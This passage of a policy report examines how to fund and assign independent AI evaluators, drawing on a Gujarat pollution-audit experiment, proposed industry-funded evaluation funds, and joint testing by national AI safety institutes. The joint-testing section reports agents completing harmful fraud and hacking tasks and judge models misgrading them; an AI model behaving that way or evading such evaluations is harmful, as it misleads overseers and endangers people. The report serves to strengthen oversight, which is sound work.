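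Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution, which is a slight overstatement. The fall came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Capping a few extreme readings reduces the average effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

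The experiment changed four things at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise their timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For instance, higher pay without checks would not improve reporting, and checks without random assignment would leave auditors wanting a reputation for leniency.

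The money in the pool was also raised for the study, not collected from the plants, so the experiment tested what happens when companies stop paying their auditors, but not whether they can pay into a fund without gaining influence over it. Gujarat went further in 2015, when it adopted software that assigns auditors at random and made plants pay a fixed cost. J-PAL reports no measurement of those later audits' accuracy.

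### How AI testing differs

Two teams testing the same AI model are less likely to get similar answers than two teams sampling the same drain with the same equipment, because AI test results depend so much on elicitation. If a repeat check finds a danger that the first evaluator missed, that evaluator may have been dishonest or just used weaker prompts. A bonus like Gujarat's could also encourage evaluators to guess what the checker will find instead of looking for something new.

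Gujarat's regulator could punish plants for what the auditors found. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. American law has no such penalty for a dangerous test result, so a developer has less reason to change its behaviour after an honest report.

Gujarat also had 42 auditing firms at work in the first year, with standard methods and certified teams. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they need access that developers control. The experiment is good evidence that choosing and paying auditors differently changes what they report, but much weaker evidence of how large the change would be in AI.

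### Three designs for a fund

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press an AI Assessment Fund to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each contribution would be about $10 million to $50 million.

That sum is now much larger. Early in 2026 Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. At 0.05%, Amazon would owe $100 million, Alphabet about $90 million and Meta about $63 million. The total of roughly $250 million is three times what IFP wants for a fully equipped CAISI, but it is an overestimate because some of the spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses, has nothing to do with AI.

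A bigger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic would escape much of the charge, because they rent much of their computing and rent does not count as capital spending. A levy on the cost of computing, whether owned or rented, would fix this, but the law would have to avoid charging both the company that builds a data centre and the developer that rents it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, use the money to help new auditing firms enter the market, and assign auditors to audits. The paper argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, will expose technical agencies to more partisan influence, so it recommends that the government oversee private auditors instead of doing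 all the testing itself. This would make it somewhat harder for politicians to influence the findings, but a president who can pressure an agency could also pressure a clearinghouse under direct government oversight.

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed rules for a common fund. A law would require companies to pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much evaluation work their systems need. A fund administrator would collect the money and hire the evaluators. The administrator would operate under the body that decides who is qualified to evaluate, but with separate governance, and a public authority would approve its budget.

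Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject technically weak plans before comparing the prices of the rest. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right expertise, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators for following their approved plans, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

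| | Koivula and Tlaie | Federation of American Scientists | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Leading developers, by agreement | Companies that opt in | Companies that need evaluation, by law |
| Who assigns the evaluator | An independent non-profit | A federal clearinghouse | A committee under the fund administrator |
| Companies' role | Advice on how to run the fund | Payment | Technical advice without a vote |

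Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations such as Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which could gain from a law requiring more evaluation. They also want the scheme to cover ordinary companies that use AI, which would create a much larger market for evaluators. Their proposed rules against favouritism still make sense, but legislators should get a second opinion on how many systems need an outside evaluator.

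### The AI Safety Fund

AI companies already have a small common fund. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The money supports research, including work on standardised third-party evaluations. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the second round gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. The Forum announced those grants in December 2025, about a year after it asked for proposals, which is too slow for testing a model before release.

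An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund at first, and Koivula and Tlaie cited that arrangement as a precedent for their own proposal. But Meridian had announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on its board.

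The second round's recipients include Apollo Research and FAR.AI, which also do work for AI developers. Nothing suggests that the companies used the grants to influence either group. But the fund's main protection against such influence disappeared when a contractor shut down. A permanent fund's rules should name a replacement administrator, or at least bar the companies from taking over.

The AI Safety Fund also leaves the main idea untested. It pays for research projects and does not assign evaluators to the contributors' models.

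### What audit and drug-review fees show

Kalkar and colleagues borrow from two American fee systems. Public companies and brokers must pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s reviews of their applications.

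The PCAOB and FDA systems are good models for collecting money, but both differ somewhat from a common AI fund. The PCAOB's fees pay for supervising auditors, while each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Drug companies still run their own trials, and the FDA reviews the results. Gujarat is the better model for assigning evaluators.

The two systems also differ in how much the fees affected the regulator's priorities. A company that dislikes the PCAOB cannot withhold its fee, and there is little evidence that the fee has made inspections more lenient. Pressure on the PCAOB has come from politicians instead. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its duties to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan.

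The fees did change what the FDA worked on. They came with deadlines for reviewing drugs, and the agency negotiates its targets with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, which benefited patients waiting for treatment. But for the first ten years the law did not let the agency spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, so the money went to approvals. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues later found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline than among other drugs, though the FDA disputed some of their data.

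An AI fee could have the same effect if developers negotiated evaluators' deadlines, or if the fee funded only pre-release tests. The law should let the fund pay for retests and investigations, and let evaluators decide how long a test needs.

### One funding round

Suppose a law creates a fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose, with a fee of 0.05% of computing costs. Five developers spend $100 billion, $60 billion, $30 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion on computing. They pay fees of $50 million, $30 million, $15 million, $4.5 million and $0.5 million, for a total of $100 million. Kalkar and colleagues suggest dividing the money among five accounts but don't say how much each should get, so the amounts here are hypothetical.

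| Account | $ million | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | 60 | Planned evaluations |
| Protected reserve | 15 | Repeat checks, retests, incidents and disputes |
| Shared methods and new entrants | 15 | Training, common tools, tests of evaluators' skill |
| Public reporting | 3 | Summaries of findings |
| Administration and oversight | 7 | Assignments, security, appeals and financial audits |

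Six staff for three months cost about $527,000 at IFP's rate. The largest cyber test priced earlier adds $128,400, and the larger of the two uplift studies adds $580,000, for a total of about $1.24 million. The fund sets a flat fee of $1.3 million per evaluation, which leaves a small margin, as Gujarat did. At that price, the core account can pay for 46 evaluations a year.

The developer that paid $15 million has a new model. Six evaluators are qualified to test it, but one consults for the developer and another has a director married to one of the developer's executives. The committee checks the plans of the remaining four and draws one by lot. The developer has five days to object and must show that the chosen evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks expertise.

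The evaluator gets $400,000 after collecting the data, $500,000 after delivering the logs and other evidence, and $400,000 with its final report. The developer approves none of these payments.

The administrator secretly selects one evaluation in five for a partial repeat. At $200,000 each, nine repeats a year cost $1.8 million. The selection is secret because evaluators would take more care over work they knew somebody would check. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, once obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from people at the board, at least one of whom hoped for a job at KPMG. The developer must also keep the exact model version available so that the second team tests the same model.

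When a second team checks this evaluation, the model completes a cyberattack in 9 of 20 attempts, compared with 2 of 20 in the first team's report. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The logs show that the second team wrote a better prompt. The first team keeps its fee because it followed its approved plan, but the committee records the miss and considers it when it next compares bids.

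The developer disputes the second team's result, saying the team tested a version without the usual safeguards. A panel from two evaluators that took no part in either test examines the logs, and the reserve pays for the panel's time. The panel finds that both teams used the same version. The fund publishes both results, the developer's objection and the panel's reasons. The developer owes the same percentage the next year as before.

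### Companies that leave, and evaluators in short supply

If the fund were voluntary, that last step would be the weakest. The largest developer supplies half the money, so it could threaten to leave after a bad report, much as a large client can threaten not to renew a contract. But its departure would hurt every evaluator rather than just one.

Some companies avoid audits even when the law requires them. About 30% of the plants in the Gujarat sample failed to submit an audit in the first year, although the regulator could legally close them for it. Some were not eligible or had shut down, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audits. An opt-in AI fund would probably have a worse version of this problem, with only careful developers joining.

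Paying several years in advance would help keep companies from withdrawing their support. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, but the board still relies on the company for more money. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy go further and propose putting money and model access into the same multiyear agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one.

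Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. The worked round used four organisations with no conflict of interest for one model: one for the test, one for the check and two for the dispute. A fund could manage with three. If each evaluator has a 40% chance of a conflict with a given developer and only six are qualified, there is an 18% chance that fewer than three have no conflict. With ten qualified evaluators, the chance is about 1%.

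A fund would therefore have to start with a few kinds of test and use its training account to bring in more evaluators. It could also borrow government testers for repeat checks. Lowering the entry standard would add evaluators faster, but picking weak evaluators at random would be fair without making their tests good.

### Who sits on the board

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers under the SEC. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Nguyen and colleagues report that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same template.

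Brokers help govern FINRA, but public governors outnumber them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a public majority may not be enough, because those governors' interests can shift over time and move the board away from public priorities. They would let industry fund shared testing tools but not the writing of standards, and would have institutions with a record of public-interest work run the evaluations.

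In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch a standards body by early 2027 with no government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) said that this body too would follow FINRA's model. But FINRA answers to the SEC, and a body that answers only to its members would lack the oversight that protects the public.

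In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. More companies will have auditors as a result, but this arrangement is even less like a neutral fund, since a company that hires its own auditor can usually replace it.

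The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them. Kalkar and colleagues apply a similar rule to the fund itself and would keep both companies and evaluators off its board. Excluding both would deprive the board of expertise, since most people who understand the tests work for one or the other. Non-voting advisory seats would keep most of that expertise.

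Industry can fund research without biasing the findings when other people control the work. Car makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees, independent of the sponsors, choose and review its research. In 2000 the institute reanalysed two studies that industry had challenged, and confirmed the link they had found between fine particles and earlier deaths.

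### The cost to small developers

A percentage fee keeps evaluation affordable for small companies. A developer that spends $20 million on computing would pay $10,000 towards an evaluation that costs $1.3 million. If each company had to buy the same evaluation itself, this developer would pay the equivalent of 6.5% of its computing budget, while a company that spends $100 billion on computing would pay 0.0013%.

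The large companies would thus pay for tests of their smaller rivals, and might respond by pressing for fewer tests, or for elaborate ones that delay a small company more than a large one. A sensible fund would start small developers with a cheap screening test and pay for a full evaluation only if that test found something worrying.

Foreign open-weight models raise a similar problem. Anyone can test Kimi K3 without its developer's help, but the developer would probably pay nothing into the fund. American companies would then fund tests of a competitor's model and have an interest in a bad result. The fund could pay for these tests from public money instead.

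### Competition law

Rivals who agree on a shared payment may also break competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, that the subscribers allege the company leaders' public support for slower AI development amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors. The case does not concern a fund, but a voluntary fund would require the companies to sign an agreement, so plaintiffs would not have to rely on similar public statements, which are weak evidence of one.

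The legal risk would depend heavily on what the companies agreed to. Sharing the cost of safety tests is fairly easy to defend, because it need not affect prices or limit what anyone sells. Agreeing to hold back a model until a joint body approves it is much riskier, as is setting up a fund that lets one company learn another's release dates or that shuts out a new competitor. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund. This would help keep each company's secrets from its rivals, but competitors would still have agreed on the payments.

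Government supervision can give more protection from antitrust liability. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange's members fix commission rates because the SEC could review them. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), it had ruled against the exchange for ordering members to cut off a dealer's telephone lines without a hearing, a decision the SEC could not review. The position of a self-regulatory body for AI with no government oversight looks more like the exchange's position in *Silver*, particularly if the body tried to exclude a developer.

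Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for a fund that only pays for tests. Regulators could specify which information companies may share and confirm that a percentage fee is acceptable, though this would not stop a private lawsuit. A levy set by Congress would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because a company that pays a legally required fee has not agreed to anything with its rivals.

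## Can countries share testing without losing control of it?

Governments, like companies, can share the cost of testing instead of each building tests for the same few models. Sharing also helps because experts are scarce and no institute has native speakers of every language in which a safeguard might fail.

Demand for sharing grew after UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Liz Kendall, the UK's technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute, and named France, Germany and Canada as partners (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). But whoever owns the shared platform, or has the developers' trust, gains power over everyone else who relies on it.

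### The network and its three exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK is coordinating it in 2026.

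| Exercise | Who led | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | One open-weight model on school mathematics, reading and 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cyber) | Safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages; cyber tests |
| July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (cyber) | AI agents in nine languages; two open-weight models on hacking tasks |

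In the 2024 pilot, three institutes gave the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, the same mathematics problems. The US measured 96.4% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. After exchanging code and logs, they traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On the reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts, and their scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). An official who saw only two of those scores might have thought they came from different models.

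For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that human reviewers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English. Local knowledge also changed what counted as harm. Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt about *The Waste Land* could not test for copyright violations in Canada, where the poem's copyright ran out in 2016.

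The third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in 23%. Some of the safe behaviour was due to incompetence, as agents working in Farsi often failed to operate the translated tools and so left harmful tasks half finished. The Canadian analysts expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. The language models that marked the agents' work disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the marking model and the language.

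UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tasks. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, though Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might behave differently. UK AISI's 2026 tests of newer, stronger models showed large gains from higher token limits, so anyone who had adopted the joint finding as a standard would have underestimated those models.

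The joint report's summary also contradicts its detailed results. The results show that a higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E and barely affected Model F, but the summary reverses the two models. The institutes had divided the analysis among themselves, which saves work but makes this kind of error easier to miss.

The network has since concentrated on guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first best-practice guide, finished in July. The guide covers comparable settings, elicitation and logs. Members are still discussing what to share. Canada's institute argues for publishing a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous biological or cyber data and working jailbreaks.

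### Who decides, and who runs the models

Adan and colleagues examine who controlled these exercises. Their framework has four dimensions:

- **Power:** who controls the evaluation?
- **Access:** on what terms, and for how long, can evaluators use the resources?
- **Adequacy:** is the test rigorous, and does it fit the place it is meant to inform?
- **Independence:** can evaluators choose, run, publish and continue their work without somebody else's approval?

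They divide power into design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computers, data, money and model access needed for the test. An institute can have one without the other, and readers can't tell which it has from a list of co-authors.

In four of the study's twelve African projects, African participants had neither kind of authority, or only a share of the design. For example, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound, but researchers in Spain designed the study and did the analysis. The analysis ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a shortage of computers does not explain why the hospitals were left out.

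In five projects, African teams controlled the design but not the infrastructure. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, depended on five separate short-term grants and credit programmes. Two of the five projects never ran a model, so their classification is provisional.

The other three teams controlled the design and at least some of the infrastructure. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of computing, funded by a Hewlett Foundation grant. South African universities used volunteers and mostly their own computers to build a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets. Lelapa AI, also in South Africa, used free Microsoft credits.

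Adan and colleagues count a foundation's grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a company's credits as only partly under its control. This helps explain why they rate Sunbird's independence "high" and Lelapa's "partial". The distinction is reasonable during a project, but both teams need new money when their projects end.

The study also coded the roles of all ten network members across the three exercises, producing 29 records, to check whether poverty explained the pattern. Singapore and the UK led part of every exercise and ran models in all three. Australia led none but ran models in two. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Canada is rich, so national income alone does not explain who runs the tests.

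### Kenya's ten fraud tasks

Kenya's institute had its largest role in the 2025 agent exercise. Its staff wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the software tools for them. They also translated tasks into Kiswahili, reviewed the agents' behaviour and helped analyse the hacking tests. Four of them are credited as authors.

Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, Moonshot, and supplied the instructions for reviewers. The automated judges disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers could therefore see that the scoring worked badly in Kiswahili, but the report doesn't mention any right for them to change the judge and rerun the test.

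That right would matter because the exercise ran each task only once per model and language. If an agent passes five of Kenya's ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate is about 24% to 76%. Kenya would need more tasks and repeated runs to tell its banks whether the agent was likely to help a fraudster.

The published record cannot show whether Kenya wanted to run the models. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Kenya and Canada may have chosen to specialise, and that "not documented" means only that a report did not mention something. The pilot report lists only its three leaders. Two of the joint exercises are also among the twelve African projects, so the evidence from the network partly overlaps with the evidence from those projects. The researchers plan interviews, which could settle some of these questions. The study does establish that an institute can write part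 of a test, receive credit for it and still have no documented way to repeat the test.

### Five ways to share

Each arrangement protects something different.

| Arrangement | Secrets | Publication | Unequal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tools | Each country keeps its own tasks and results | Each country decides | Software is free; staff and computing are not |
| Mutual recognition | Tasks can stay at home, but partners must be able to inspect the method | The testing country decides, and others rely on it | Saves repeat tests, but poorer countries may only receive results |
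| Bilateral agreement | Two governments can set up secure exchanges | Open to negotiation | The better-funded partner usually sets the terms |
| Regional body | One set of rules for all members | The body decides | A common budget pays |
| Jointly owned facility | Sensitive material sits in one place | The owners must agree | Members can pay according to income |

Common tools are the easiest to adopt. The pilot used Inspect and Moonshot, and a country can use either without showing anyone its results. But the same software can produce different scores if the settings differ.

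**Mutual recognition** would go further, with one country accepting another's result without repeating the test. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and passed inspections. AI testing has no equally settled methods. On a mathematics test with known answers, the three institutes got scores that differed by more than six points before they corrected their code.

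The UK has chosen bilateral agreements with Australia and Germany. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, from May 2026, promises shared information, joint research and possible staff exchanges, but does not mention a common budget or access to models. The Australian Government noted that it was still setting up its institute at the time.

*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany decided to create its own institute only in June. The German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* makes promises similar to Australia's and says the cooperation respects the powers of the EU AI Office. These agreements can help a new institute train quickly, but they do not let the institute test a model that the UK has and it does not.

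The UK has the same problem with the United States. In 2024 the two countries signed a memorandum to develop tests together (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*), but in September 2026 the White House still asked for new models to be held back from UK AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill. The value of an agreement with UK AISI therefore depends on UK AISI's own access to models.

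A regional body can have firmer access to models. The EU AI Office can demand access under European law, and it ran hacking tests in the 2025 exercise. Small EU member states benefit from this work without buying their own computers, but they have to accept the office's priorities.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, is one model for a jointly owned facility. Richer member states pay more, but each state has one vote on CERN's council. The founding treaty also requires CERN to publish its results and do no military work. An AI facility could adopt the same funding and voting rules, but it could not adopt the publication rule if it tested whether models could help people build or use weapons.

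### Central control or many testers?

Security is the best argument for central control. If each institute that holds a dangerous set of tasks has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten. A single testing team can also use the same settings for every model and start at once. The pilot took weeks of meetings to compare three public tests, which would be far too slow during an attack.

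The pilot also gives the best argument against relying on one team. If only Singapore had run the mathematics test, its faulty result of 89.9% would have gone uncorrected. Local teams notice errors that a central team is likely to miss, such as an expired copyright or a judge that misreads Kiswahili. If a group of countries depends on one institute for access, a single request from the US government can cut off all of them.

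Chemical weapons inspectors have a workable compromise. Their organisation controls the samples but sends each one to at least two laboratories, which must keep passing tests of their skill. AI institutes could likewise restrict the most dangerous tasks to two or three cleared teams in different countries. Tests for fraud or leaked passwords need much less secrecy, so any member should be able to run them.

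### Terms that let a junior partner work alone

More money on the old terms would not fix Kenya's position. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and receive computing power and model access directly. Access should last several years under written terms, and participants should be free to publish separately and keep the tools they helped build.

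A funder could write these conditions into a grant. The partner would hold the accounts in its own name and receive the full test: the tasks, tools, scoring instructions, logs and exact model version. For a closed model, the developer would have to keep that version available for an agreed period. Before using an automated judge, the partner would compare its judgments with those of local reviewers. The lead institute could ask the partner to withhold dangerous details, but not to withhold a result because it is awkward.

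Repeating the test costs much less than keeping the staff who can do it. Running 156 tasks five times on two models takes 1,560 runs, which would cost $3,120 in computing at a hypothetical $2 each. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each run and earns $20 an hour, reviewing them adds $5,200. Two engineers at a hypothetical $60,000 each would cost $120,000 a year, so most of the grant should pay for permanent posts.

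Some of that money should come from outside the lead government. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests joint funding for members that lack resources. Philanthropy could also help. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. It listed independent evaluation as one of the roles middle powers could play.

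The grant should also require the partner to repeat one test from start to finish within the first year, without access to the lead's platform. If the partner can't, the funder should pay to provide whatever was missing, such as a password, a translated tool or an engineer. If the two countries get different scores, they should exchange logs, as the pilot teams did, and each should publish its own result.
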